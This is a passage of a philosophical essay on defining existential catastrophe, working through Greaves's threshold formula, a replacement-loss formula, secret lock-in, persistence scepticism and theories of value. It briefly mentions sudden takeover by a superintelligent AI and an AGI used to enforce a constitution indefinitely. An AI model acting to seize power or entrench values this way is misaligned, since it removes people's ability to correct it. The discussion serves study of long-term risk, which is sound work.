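Greaves puts the comparison with the expected future into a precise form. Let V be the expected value of the future before taking some event into account. Let V_C be its expected value if the event happens, and V_X its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α × (V − V_X)

The left side is the loss from the event. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, which is the value of the future as defined earlier. The threshold α is a large fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

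If the expected future is worth 100 and extinction 0, an event has to leave less than 10 points to count at α = 90%, and less than 50 to count at α = 50%. This settles some of the cases that words such as "drastic" and "dismal" left open:

- Forty systems of temples leave 70 points, so they don't count at either threshold.
- Forty systems in torment leave 20 points, so they count at 50% but not at 90%.
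- Sixty systems in torment leave −20 points, so they count at both.

A future worth exactly 50 doesn't count even at the lower threshold, because the loss has to be greater than half.

Before the temple builders took all hundred systems, the expected value of the future was only 40. The takeover reduced it by 15, to 25. That loss was less than half of 40, so the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. If people had expected the full 100, the same outcome would have been a loss of 75, which counts as an existential catastrophe under a 50% threshold but not under a 90% threshold.

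### A formula for replacement

Greaves's paper doesn't specify how the loss depends on what replaces the lost good. If the value of the whole future is the sum of the values of its parts, a formula follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose the future is worth V, on a scale where painless extinction is worth 0, and a catastrophe replaces a share s of that value with something worth r times as much. Then r is 0 if the replacement has no value, between 0 and 1 if it is good but less valuable than the original, and negative if it is bad.

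- The unchanged part is still worth (1 − s)V.
- The changed part was worth sV and is now worth r × sV.
- The new total is therefore (1 − s + rs)V.
- The loss is V minus the new total, which comes to s(1 − r)V.

The loss is **s(1 − r)** as a fraction of the future's value. The following results are for a catastrophe that changes sixty of a hundred equal units.

| What happens to the sixty units | r | New total | Fraction lost |
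|---|---|---|---|
| They become empty | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| They hold goods worth a tenth as much | 0.1 | 40 + 6 = 46 | 54% |
| They hold bads as intense as the lost goods | −1 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 120% |

Counting star systems gives the right share, s, for the formula only if each system would have held the same amount of value. If the temple builders take the ten richest systems, and these would have held half of all the value, s is 50%, not 10%.

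The relative value r also has to use the same comparison as the rest of the calculation. A temple system is worth 0.25 of an excellent one. In the case where people expected a future worth 40, they expected an average of 0.4 from each of the hundred systems, so r is 0.25 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625. If all hundred are replaced, the formula gives a loss of 37.5%, the same as in the first table. Using r = 0.25 would give 75%, which is the shortfall from the best future rather than the expected one.

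### Finding the relative value

It is hard to say what makes a value ratio such as r = 0.25 true. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines such ratios using gambles. A eutopia, or near-best future, is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

The same idea works for other ratios. Suppose the choice is between a hundred temple systems for certain and a gamble that gives either a hundred excellent systems or painless extinction. If the two options are equally good when the chance of getting the excellent systems is 25%, the temple systems are worth a quarter as much as the excellent ones, and r is 0.25. If the options are equally good at 60%, r is 0.6.

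For bad outcomes, extinction has to be the certain option, because no gamble between good and neutral outcomes could be as bad as guaranteed torment. The gamble is between a hundred excellent systems, with probability q, and a hundred systems in torment. If this gamble is exactly as good as extinction, then q + (1 − q)r = 0, so r = −q/(1 − q). Someone who needs a 50% chance of the excellent systems to balance the risk of torment has an r of −1. For someone who needs a 75% chance, r is −3, and for someone who needs 90%, it is −9.

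Numbers found this way partly reflect a person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might refuse to bet humanity's survival on a 60% chance of excellence, even if they didn't think much of the temples. The test would then assign the temples a high value only because the person didn't want to gamble with extinction. Knowing why someone rejects a gamble therefore helps us judge whether their answer measures how good the temples are.

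### What follows from the formula

A pure loss removes exactly the share of value it affects, so it can never exceed 100%. When something bad replaces the lost value, the total loss can exceed 100%, and the future is then worse than painless extinction.

Inferior replacement is always less bad than emptying the same share of the future. The future loses 30 points if forty systems hold temples and 40 if those systems are empty. This holds only for equal shares. If people could confine a disaster to twenty-five systems by leaving those empty, they would lose 25 points, which is less than the 30 lost with temples in forty.

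The loss passes the threshold when the share that changes, s, exceeds α/(1 − r). It equals the loss from extinction when s = 1/(1 − r).

| Relative value of the replacement | Share needed at α = 50% | Share needed at α = 90% | Share at which the loss equals extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never enough | Never enough | Never |
| 0.25 | More than 66.7% | Never enough | Never |
| 0.1 | More than 55.6% | Never enough | Never |
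| 0 (empty) | More than 50% | More than 90% | 100% |
| −1 | More than 25% | More than 45% | 50% |
| −3 | More than 12.5% | More than 22.5% | 25% |
| −9 | More than 5% | More than 9% | 10% |

At α = 90%, a replacement qualifies only if the loss is greater than 90%. Bads as intense as the lost goods meet this threshold if they fill just over 45% of the future. Goods worth a tenth or more of the original never meet it, even if they replace everything, because the loss is then at most 90% (exactly 90% when r = 0.1).

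The choice of threshold therefore matters most for inferior replacement. If α rises from 50% to 90%, torment with r = −1 has to fill nearly twice as much of the future to count, and temples worth a quarter of the original no longer count at all. Ord's world with a single fundamentalist religion would qualify at 90% only if life there were worth less than a tenth of what people would otherwise have had. Many religious societies would surely be better than that, even if their members were missing a great deal.

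The formula also works for futures divided among different groups, which *Beyond Existential Risk* considers quite possible. The total loss is the sum of s(1 − r) for each group. Suppose people had expected a hundred excellent systems, but thirty go to the temple builders, twenty stay empty and ten become places of torment.

- The temples cost 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 points.
- The empty systems cost 20 points.
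- The torment costs 10 × 2 = 20 points.

The total loss is 62.5 points, which leaves 37.5. The ten systems in torment account for nearly a third of the loss, although they are a sixth of the systems that changed. Averaging over all sixty changed systems could hide this. Their average value is slightly below zero, which makes the catastrophe look much like a pure loss, even though one part of it is a bad replacement and another is an inferior one.

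The formula doesn't apply to bads that don't replace anything, though Greaves's inequality still does. In her example "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them for their whole lives. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and things go back to normal. The later future is as good as it would have been, so no share of it has changed. But if the suffering is worth −100 and the rest of the future is still worth 100, the sadist has reduced the total by as much as extinction would. In cases like this, the value of the added suffering has to go into the sum directly. Greaves discusses the example as a reason to require that the loss be permanent, which would exclude the example.

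### When extinction is the wrong benchmark

Extinction is a suitable benchmark only if it would be very bad. If people already expect a future worse than extinction, V − V_X is negative, and the definition gives absurd results.

Suppose the forecast is that sixty of the hundred systems will be in torment, so V is −20. With α at 90%, the right side of the inequality is 0.9 × (−20) = −18. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −18, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Turning five of the tormented systems into flourishing ones would also count, because it would raise the total by 10 points, and a loss of −10 is greater than −18. Painless extinction would raise the total by 20, and a loss of −20 is less than −18, so it would not be an existential catastrophe.

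The definition becomes unreliable even before the expected value turns negative. Suppose people expect fifty-one flourishing systems and forty-nine in torment, for a total of 2. If one more system goes from flourishing to torment, the total falls to 0, which counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold because all of the future's value is lost. The same change in a future worth 100 would remove only 2% of its value. When large amounts of good and bad nearly cancel out, the value of the future is too small to be a sensible baseline for measuring losses.

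People could think the expected future is worse than extinction, or not much better, for several reasons. Greaves mentions views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. She also mentions the view that humans do so much harm to other species that early human extinction would be better overall, even if we simply add up all welfare. *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar result for theories in which value doesn't simply add up and which limit how good the future can be but not how bad. And on the equivalence views mentioned earlier, painless extinction might involve no loss.

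A different problem arises if another species would replace humanity. In a comment on Greaves, a contributor to the EA Forum argues that another intelligent and sentient species would very probably evolve if humans died out. The contributor estimates a 0.05% chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be an existential catastrophe, and expects the new species to be about as good as humans. If that were right and V_X meant only the end of humans, extinction would leave an expected value of about 99.95 out of 100, a loss of about 0.05 points, which is less than the loss from building temples in a single system.

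The estimate depends on how readily intelligence evolves, and Earth has so far produced only one species capable of building an advanced civilisation. But we can set the benchmark without settling this, because Greaves's broad definition of humanity would include a species that evolved here later. V_X should be the value of a future in which neither humans nor any such successors exist.

That doesn't help people who think the expected future is bad. Greaves leaves open which benchmark they should use instead, because it probably depends on why they don't think extinction would be very bad. For example, she says that if their reason is the harm that humans do to animals, the benchmark could be the value of human lives considered on their own.

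In an invented example, human lives in the expected future are worth 100 and the harm to animals is −120, so the total is −20. Extinction would improve matters, but the benchmark is now 100. If a dictatorship reduced the value of human lives to 5 and did nothing for animals, the loss would be 95 points, which counts as an existential catastrophe at a 90% threshold. An event that changed nothing would involve no loss and would not count.

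This solution is of no use to someone who thinks that human lives themselves contain more bad than good. More generally, the inequality could use any positive amount of value, B, in place of the cost of extinction:

V − V_C > α × B

Since B is positive, an event that changes nothing or improves the future cannot count as a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several quantities that could serve as B, although it uses them to put competing moral theories on a common scale.

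- *The range* is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. It is positive for anyone who thinks some outcomes are better than others. But if the best future is worth 100 and the worst −100, the range is 200, and extinction costs exactly half of it. Extinction would then not count at α = 50%, so α would have to be lower.
- *The best outcome compared with zero* works for people who think a good future is possible but unlikely. It fails for anyone who thinks that no future could be better than zero.
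- *The worst outcome compared with zero* works for those pessimists, since they don't doubt that things could be much worse than nothing.
- *The variance* depends on how widely the values of outcomes differ. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as value and could be B, but people would first have to agree on which outcomes to include and how much weight to give each.
- *A standard difference* is the gap between two outcomes that people choose in advance.

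The paper's example of a standard difference is the gap between the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, which is far too small for this purpose. A better pair would be a future in which most people live under a permanent and brutal dictatorship, and an equally large future in which they live as people in free countries do now. People who disagree about whether humanity should continue could still agree that this gap is enormous, though each would have to estimate its size on their own scale of value.

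Extinction is still the more convenient benchmark for anyone confident that the expected future is much better than nothing, because it lets them compare other catastrophes with extinction directly. They should first check that V − V_X is positive and not close to zero.

One could also set a fixed level of value instead of measuring losses. Stefánsson discusses a definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson, in which an outcome is catastrophic if its utility, a measure of how desirable it is, is at or below some level. If the level were 10, a future worth −20 would be a catastrophe whatever people had expected. This is a reasonable way to classify outcomes, but it doesn't identify which events caused the catastrophe. If the forecast is already −20, the outcome is catastrophic even after an event that changes nothing. Peterson also considers more complicated versions, which measure how far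 an outcome falls short of the highest utility possible in the situation, or of the highest expected utility available. These versions again require choosing a comparison.

### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

Any exact threshold treats some nearly identical futures differently. With r = −1 and α at 50%, torment in twenty-six systems is an existential catastrophe, but torment in twenty-five is not. Stefánsson makes the same point about Peterson's definition, under which an outcome exactly at the limit would stop being catastrophic if it improved by the smallest possible amount.

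Related definitions have this problem too. *Extinction of the human species* notes that definitions of a global catastrophe usually differ in how severe the harm has to be. The definition mentioned earlier requires only 10 million deaths, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or eighty times as many.

Greaves accepts that the value of α is "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and considers this desirable, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. An exact number would give a false impression of precision. This is a good answer to the complaint about the twenty-sixth system, because "tall" is a useful word even though one millimetre can't make the difference between being tall and not.

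It is less convincing as a defence of leaving α anywhere between 50% and 90%. If lesser goods replace everything, the loss is 1 − r, so every complete replacement with an r between 0.1 and 0.5 meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. That range goes beyond borderline cases to include the hundred temple systems and probably many of the societies people have in mind when they worry about humanity settling for too little. Anyone who applies the definition to an inferior replacement should therefore say which α they are using.

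An alternative is to define a catastrophe by a natural break instead of a number. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Stefánsson also discusses, defines a catastrophe as producing a harm "so great and sudden" that it seems discontinuous with the events before it. That definition would cover a nuclear war but exclude a gradual loss of value over thousands of years, like Bostrom's whimpers, however much value was lost by the end.

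Whether a loss counts as a catastrophe can also depend on what counts as one event. Stefánsson compares the Kaprun train accident in Austria, which killed 155 people, with 155 deaths in separate road accidents. Most people would call only the first a catastrophe. But if all the road deaths resulted from a single decision to raise the speed limit, it might be reasonable to treat them as one outcome, which could then also be a catastrophe.

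Long-term losses can be divided in the same way. Suppose the temple builders expand four times, and each expansion removes 30% of the value people expect at that point. The total falls from 100 to 70, 49, about 34 and finally 24. No single expansion removes more than half of the remaining value, but together they remove 76% of the original. If the expansions are part of one process, it makes sense to compare the final total with what people expected before the process began.

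Measuring a loss as a fraction of the remaining value can also make a small loss look large. In the dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 1. If the chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call both events existential catastrophes, since each removes most of the expected value that was left, even though the first loss is 99 times as large as the second.

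For these reasons, the size of the loss is more informative than the label "catastrophe". Stefánsson points out that someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility cares only about how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, not whether it falls below a threshold for catastrophe. Such a person would treat a loss of 49% almost exactly like a loss of 51%.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a much lower threshold for what should get attention. It defines "grand challenges" as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. A decision that determined whether believers got forty systems for their temples would change that value by 30%, three hundred times the minimum, even though the temples would not be an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds.

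## Judging when it has happened and whether it will last

Extinction happens at a definite time and is permanent, whereas replacing good value with worse value can take centuries, escape notice or turn out to be reversible. If the temple builders win control of forty star systems this year, they will still need a thousand years to build the temples, and before then they might lose their faith or lose control of the systems. Whether a catastrophe has already happened depends on whether we judge the takeover by what actually follows or by what people now have reason to expect.

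### Results and expectations

Philosophers call a judgement *ex post* if it depends on what actually follows, and *ex ante* if it depends on what people could expect beforehand. Greaves first considers an ex post definition, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value.

Nobody could confidently apply this definition when the event happens. If a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 95% chance of lasting, there is a 5% chance that the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe, and people might have to wait millennia to find out. They could still try to prevent such takeovers, because existential *risk* is a matter of probability however we define the catastrophe.

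The definition also counts some very ordinary events as existential catastrophes. In Greaves's example, the event is helping a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom afterwards, and so which people are born. Through a chain of such changes, a permanent totalitarian regime comes to power a century later.

Greaves finds this verdict a little strange but probably harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the regime, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to one, so the verdict gives no one a reason to refuse to help strangers cross the road.

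Someone could avoid the verdict by counting only harm that is part of the event itself. This would still count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami, but not the regime that followed the road crossing. Greaves rejects this restriction because it would also exclude the clearest existential catastrophes, which do most of their damage over the whole future that follows. For example, nobody may be worse off on the day the temple builders take control.

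The definition could instead require a causal chain that people could have predicted, or one that small changes in circumstances wouldn't have broken. That would exclude the road crossing, but the definition would then depend largely on expectations. Greaves therefore thinks it may be more natural to define a catastrophe by the loss of expected value, as in the inequality described earlier.

### A secretly permanent dictatorship

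Expected value depends on probabilities, and Greaves begins with *evidential* probabilities, which measure how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. Defining a catastrophe as an event that lowers this person's expectations has two problems. After extinction, nobody is left to have expectations. And if people learn only ten years after a dictatorship takes over that it is permanent, their expectations fall ten years late.

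Greaves's solution is to take the probabilities at one time and work out how they would differ if the event happened. This can be done by *conditioning* or by *counterfactual imaging*, and her case "Secret lock-in" shows why the choice matters. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and the public reasonably hopes to overthrow the regime within a lifetime. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The question is whether the public's discovery of this would itself be an existential catastrophe.

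Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of the world that all fit the public's evidence. In 100 of them, the regime is permanent and the future is worth 0. In the other 900 versions, people will overthrow it and the future is worth 100. The expected value of the future is therefore 90. Apparent proof that the regime is permanent becomes public in 99 of the 100 permanent worlds and in 1 of the 900 temporary ones.

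Conditioning on the discovery means keeping only the worlds where the proof comes out. That leaves 100 worlds, and the regime is permanent in 99 of them, so the expected value is 1. The proof didn't make the regime permanent; people only learned from it that a disaster had already happened. Yet the expected value has fallen by 89 of its 90 points, so the discovery seems to count as an existential catastrophe even at a 90% threshold.

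Counterfactual imaging keeps every world. For each world where the proof doesn't appear, we ask what would have happened if it had, holding the earlier facts fixed, and move that world's probability to the resulting world. If several results were possible, we divide the probability among them according to their chances. The one permanent world without proof becomes a permanent world with proof, and the 899 temporary worlds without proof become temporary worlds with misleading proof. The discovery therefore leaves the expected value at 90.

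| | Permanent worlds | Temporary worlds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| After conditioning on it | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| After imaging on it | 100 | 900 | 90 |

Imaging counts only the changes that the discovery would cause, so it excludes the inference that if the proof came out, the regime would probably be permanent. That is a good inference from evidence to its cause, but Greaves calls such reasoning "backtracking" because it revises the past to fit a supposed change in the present. Decision theorists use imaging for the same purpose in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a choice is evidence that a person will be rich but can't make the person rich. If the discovery caused the resistance to give up in some of the temporary worlds, imaging would count that loss.

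Greaves doesn't think conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources here. There is probably no way to make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. She still prefers a definition that treats the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe.

The result of imaging also depends on how we describe the event. Suppose the public expected a future worth 100 before the takeover. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" reduces this to 90, which is too small a loss to count as a catastrophe. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can ever remove it" reduces it to 0. Members of the inner circle, who know about the technology, would get 0 from either description. Greaves accepts that the verdict depends on whose evidence we use, so anyone who gives a verdict should say whose evidence it uses and whether the event includes the lock-in.

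Past catastrophes are also difficult to judge. Suppose a permanent regime took over in 2010, everyone has known since then, and someone asks in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so conditioning or imaging on the takeover changes nothing, and the loss appears to be zero. One answer is to use the evidence from just before the takeover. Greaves also compares the difficulty to a problem in the philosophy of science, where evidence scientists already have seems unable to support a new theory. She expects a solution to that problem would work here too.

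### Objective chances

Greaves's alternative is to use *objective chances*, which don't depend on what anyone knows. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whatever people believe about it. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and such figures may be estimates of an objective chance.

Secret lock-in is straightforward if we use objective chances. The chance that the regime will be permanent is close to 1 as soon as it takes over with its technology, and the discovery doesn't raise that chance. We can compare the expected value at two dates, without conditioning or imaging on the takeover.

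These chances can't come from fundamental physics, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event could reduce the expected value. Greaves suggests taking the chances from theories that describe the world on a larger scale. But biology, psychology and social science describe it at different levels and may give different chances, and it isn't clear which to use. She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities and imaging, though she thinks someone more worried about past catastrophes could reasonably choose chances.

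Chances are also useful for judging gradual replacements, because we can compare the chances at the start and end of a century even if no single event in between stands out.

### What counts as potential

In Greaves's "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", humanity has a 1% chance of escaping a dictatorship, so the expected value of its future falls from 100 to 1, but the best remaining future is still worth 100. Those who define potential by the best remaining future might reply that only "live" possibilities count, which would exclude the freak quantum fluctuation that reassembles humanity after extinction. Greaves answers that whether a possibility is live depends on how probable it is. A cut-off would also put humanity's potential under the dictatorship at 100 if a 1% chance counts as live and at 0 if it doesn't. Expected value instead weights the chance of escape by its probability.

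Greaves's objection to measuring potential by the best possible course of action applies to the temple builders too. On that measure, humanity's potential is as great as ever, because the builders could decide at any time to knock down their temples and use the systems well. But how much value is at stake depends on how likely they are to do so. Greaves concludes that loss of potential is best understood as loss of expected value.

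If people do escape from the dictatorship, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe ex post, because most of the future's value survived. It was still one ex ante, and the escape was an existential eucatastrophe because it restored so much expected value. The ex ante judgement explains why it was worth doing almost anything to prevent the takeover, even though it turned out much less bad than people had feared.

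### Whether the loss must be permanent

In Greaves's "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a sadist creates suffering worth −100 this century, but the future after that is still worth 100. Counted from today, the future is worth 0 instead of 100, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Counted from 2200, it is worth 100 with or without the sadist. Greaves would call a loss permanent only if a large fraction of the remaining value is missing no matter what date we count from, so this loss doesn't qualify.

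She requires permanence because the catastrophes that people actually worry about reduce welfare for the whole of the future, and none of them involves a short spike of suffering on this scale. A narrower definition keeps attention on the realistic cases, but it covers fewer possibilities, takes longer to state, and can give different labels to two events with equally large losses. Measuring how bad a replacement is doesn't require permanence as a separate condition, because duration already affects the share replaced. Suppose every year of the future would have been equally valuable, and temples worth a quarter as much occupy all hundred systems for the first tenth of that time. The share replaced is 10%, and the loss is 7.5%.

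In a very long future, a replacement has to be extraordinarily stable to do that much damage. If the future would last a billion years and a regime has a 1% chance of falling each century, the regime will last about 10,000 years on average, or 0.001% of the future. To last for half the future on average, it would need a chance of falling of about one in six million per century. In the escape-hatch case, by contrast, 1% is the chance that people will *ever* overthrow the regime.

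### What could make a replacement last

The better alternative would also have to last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that a person makes a persistent difference only if both the state they bring about and the state they prevent would last. If a rival sect would have built the same temples a century later anyway, the builders' victory prevents only a century of better use.

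A state of values, power or institutions is *locked in* if it is very unlikely ever to be reversed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the moment of lock-in by a drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The uncertainty is notable before that moment, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a non-negligible probability.

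Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, calls this the best available definition and explains why simpler ones fail. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody could leave would exclude a society whose rulers could change it but never will. Defining it as a society staying the same would exclude a civilisation trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The preferred definition has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree.

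In terms of the replacement formula, lock-in could fix the share replaced, the relative value of the replacement, or both.

*Resource shares.* *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to hit specific targets light years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources. If so, whoever gets a system first could keep it indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour the richest. The defenders' advantage would make the temple builders' share permanent, but they could still change their minds about building temples.

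*Values.* Today's rulers die, and they can't fully control what their successors believe. Forethought describes how technology could remove both limits. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design new people who share their values. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt the faith. A dictator whose population was designed to be loyal wouldn't need surveillance. If the temple builders fixed their values in this way, the relative value of what they do with their systems would stay the same for as long as they kept those systems.

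*Institutions.* Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. A dominant government would build an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution, and give it enough power over the police and the military to do so. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. Such a constitution could reserve forty systems for temples and forbid any other use of them.

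A regime might not need any of these technologies when it takes power. It could hold on for ten years by ordinary means, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. The regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance instead stays at 10% per period, the regime has about a 6% chance of lasting through 27 periods, which total more than a billion years because each is twice as long as the last. Lock-in therefore depends on both how secure rulers are at the start and whether they can keep making themselves more secure.

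According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects events this century to determine about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. These estimates are personal judgements, since nobody has yet seen an AGI enforce a constitution or a civilisation defend a star system.

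### The case that effects fade

Plenty of historical evidence suggests that replacements won't last, however, because even the most powerful rulers' achievements have tended to fade. In an example from Forethought's essay, Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass only a few years later. If every regime and ideology fades this way, only extinction has permanent effects, and replacements matter much less than they seem to.

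In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad defends a version of this view that he calls *persistence scepticism*, on which most of our actions don't make a large and lasting difference to the future. He thinks the probability of a long-term effect usually falls quickly as the size of the effect grows. For example, suppose an action's possible long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of saving ten lives. The chance that it does more good than saving fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical effects are so unlikely that they hardly affect the action's expected value.

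This is a reason to doubt that a typical election or war will shape the next billion years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a group that gains control of forty star systems will do so, because Thorstad's claim is about most actions and allows exceptions. He grants that the search for asteroids large enough to cause human extinction may be one.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the mechanisms themselves in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it still decays and people keep altering it. Immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world, since immortals could compete with each other. He thinks even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion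 years.

Forethought responds to the historical evidence by arguing that the causes of change may end. Mary's policy ended because she died and couldn't choose her successor's beliefs. A ruler who didn't die, or whose successors were exact copies, wouldn't have that problem. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent. Checking each version against a stored original would also guard against the kind of drift Hanson sees in firms.

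Hanson doubts that an AGI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its mind to be kept stable, and no existing technology settles that question. He argues that aliens would limit how long a replacement could last, but a billion years of temples would still be a huge loss. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in by limiting competition could cause one itself.

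Effects might also last without anyone being able to predict them. Thorstad calls this problem "washing out", and Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper distinguishes it from effects that don't last. Forethought, however, uses "wash out" for effects that fade. Tarsney notes that expert forecasts of politics and economics sometimes do little better than chance, and that accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. He knows of no comparable data on forecasts more than a century ahead. Like the road crossing, replacements that nobody could predict could be catastrophes ex post, even though the events that led to them wouldn't have reduced the expected value beforehand.

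This uncertainty doesn't make extinction the only catastrophe worth preventing. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Preventing human extinction would then partly determine *which* civilisation exists, so its value would depend on whether ours is likely to be better. An AI takeover raises the same question, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. People who think it is hopeless to predict how good different civilisations will be can't consistently call such a takeover bad for the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that persistence scepticism supports preserving Earth-originating civilisation, whoever runs it, but not preventing existential catastrophes in general.

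In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers actions with infinitely many later effects, which are randomly good or bad. He argues that any initial advantage of one action over another disappears as a proportion of the total. If this is right, it undermines the case for trying to prevent extinction as much as the case for trying to prevent replacement.

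### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this *decisive* type, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an *accumulative* type. In the accumulative type, smaller AI-related harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken the systems society depends on. These harms can reinforce one another until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse from which people never recover.

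It is hard to say when such a catastrophe happens. As with the temple builders' four expansions, the whole decline can pass the threshold even if no single stage does. Suppose the expected value of the future falls gradually from 100 to 35 over forty years, and ten years later a financial crisis triggers a collapse that reduces it to 0. If the threshold is a 50% loss, the catastrophe happened before the crisis, because 65 of the 100 points were already gone, even though the crisis may look like the catastrophe. Greaves's definition based on objective chances allows this comparison, as long as we choose a starting date before the decline.

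Kasirzadeh's accumulative type still ends in a collapse, but a gradual replacement need not. A civilisation could give a little more of its resources to temples every century and remain peaceful and well organised throughout. Its stability would make matters worse, because it could keep the temples for a billion years, whereas a more fragile civilisation might abandon them after a crisis.

The decisive moment may also come long before the change is visible. Forethought thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have influenced the far future in this way. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States leads the development of superintelligent AI and builds those values into permanent institutions, the framers' decisions will have had a lasting and predictable effect on the far future, one they would have welcomed. Decisions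 that entrench worse values could have effects that last just as long.

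## How the theory of value changes the verdict

People can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is better than extinction. The scores for the star systems depend on the assumptions that values add up, that a temple system is worth a quarter of an excellent one, and that a system in torment is exactly as bad as an excellent one is good. Many theories of value reject at least one of these assumptions.

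The test cases are three futures, each with sixty excellent systems. The future is worth 60 if the other forty systems are empty (a pure loss), 70 if they hold temples (an inferior replacement) and 20 if they are in torment (a bad replacement).

### Views on which value adds up

On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being. The scores above follow if each inhabited system has ten billion people and each person's well-being is 100 in an excellent life, 25 in a temple life and −100 in a life of torment.

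On the total view, the number of people matters as much as how well they live. If the worshippers lived so frugally that fifty billion of them could fit in one system, a temple system would be worth a quarter more than an excellent one, and the builders would have improved the future. The total view also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

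People who want to avoid this conclusion can adopt a *critical-level view*. As Tarsney and Thomas (2020) define it in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, this view subtracts a constant, the critical level, from each person's well-being and adds up the results, so an extra life makes things better only if its well-being is above that level. With a critical level of 30, an excellent life counts as 70, a temple life as −5 and a life of torment as −130. If we rescale these so that an excellent system is again worth 1, the temple future is worth about 57. This is slightly less than if the forty systems were empty, so the temples are now a bad replacement, even though every worshipper has a life worth living. The torment future is worth about −14, which is worse than extinction.

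Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a less exotic example. Future societies might run huge numbers of digital beings for one task each and then shut them down. Even if these beings were happy throughout, their lives might be too short to reach the critical level, so the future could have negative value.

The critical level also has the awkward result that a future of torment can be better than a much larger contented one. A hundred systems of contented worshippers would be worth about −7, while a single system in torment, with the other ninety-nine empty, would be worth about −2. Tarsney and Thomas note that problems of this kind are arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

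On the *average view*, what matters is average well-being, so an extra life improves the world only if it is better than the average of all other lives, including those of past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when this background population is large enough, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. They argue that the actual background population is much larger than today's human population, since Earth alone has had life for about four billion years and now has trillions of vertebrates.

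Someone who holds the average view therefore has to know how well those other creatures fare. If their average is 10, the temple lives are better than empty systems, though still worse than excellent lives. If most animals have suffered more than they enjoyed and the average is −10, even people with a well-being of −5 would raise it, so on this view a future full of mildly miserable people would be better than extinction.

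### Views that give suffering extra weight

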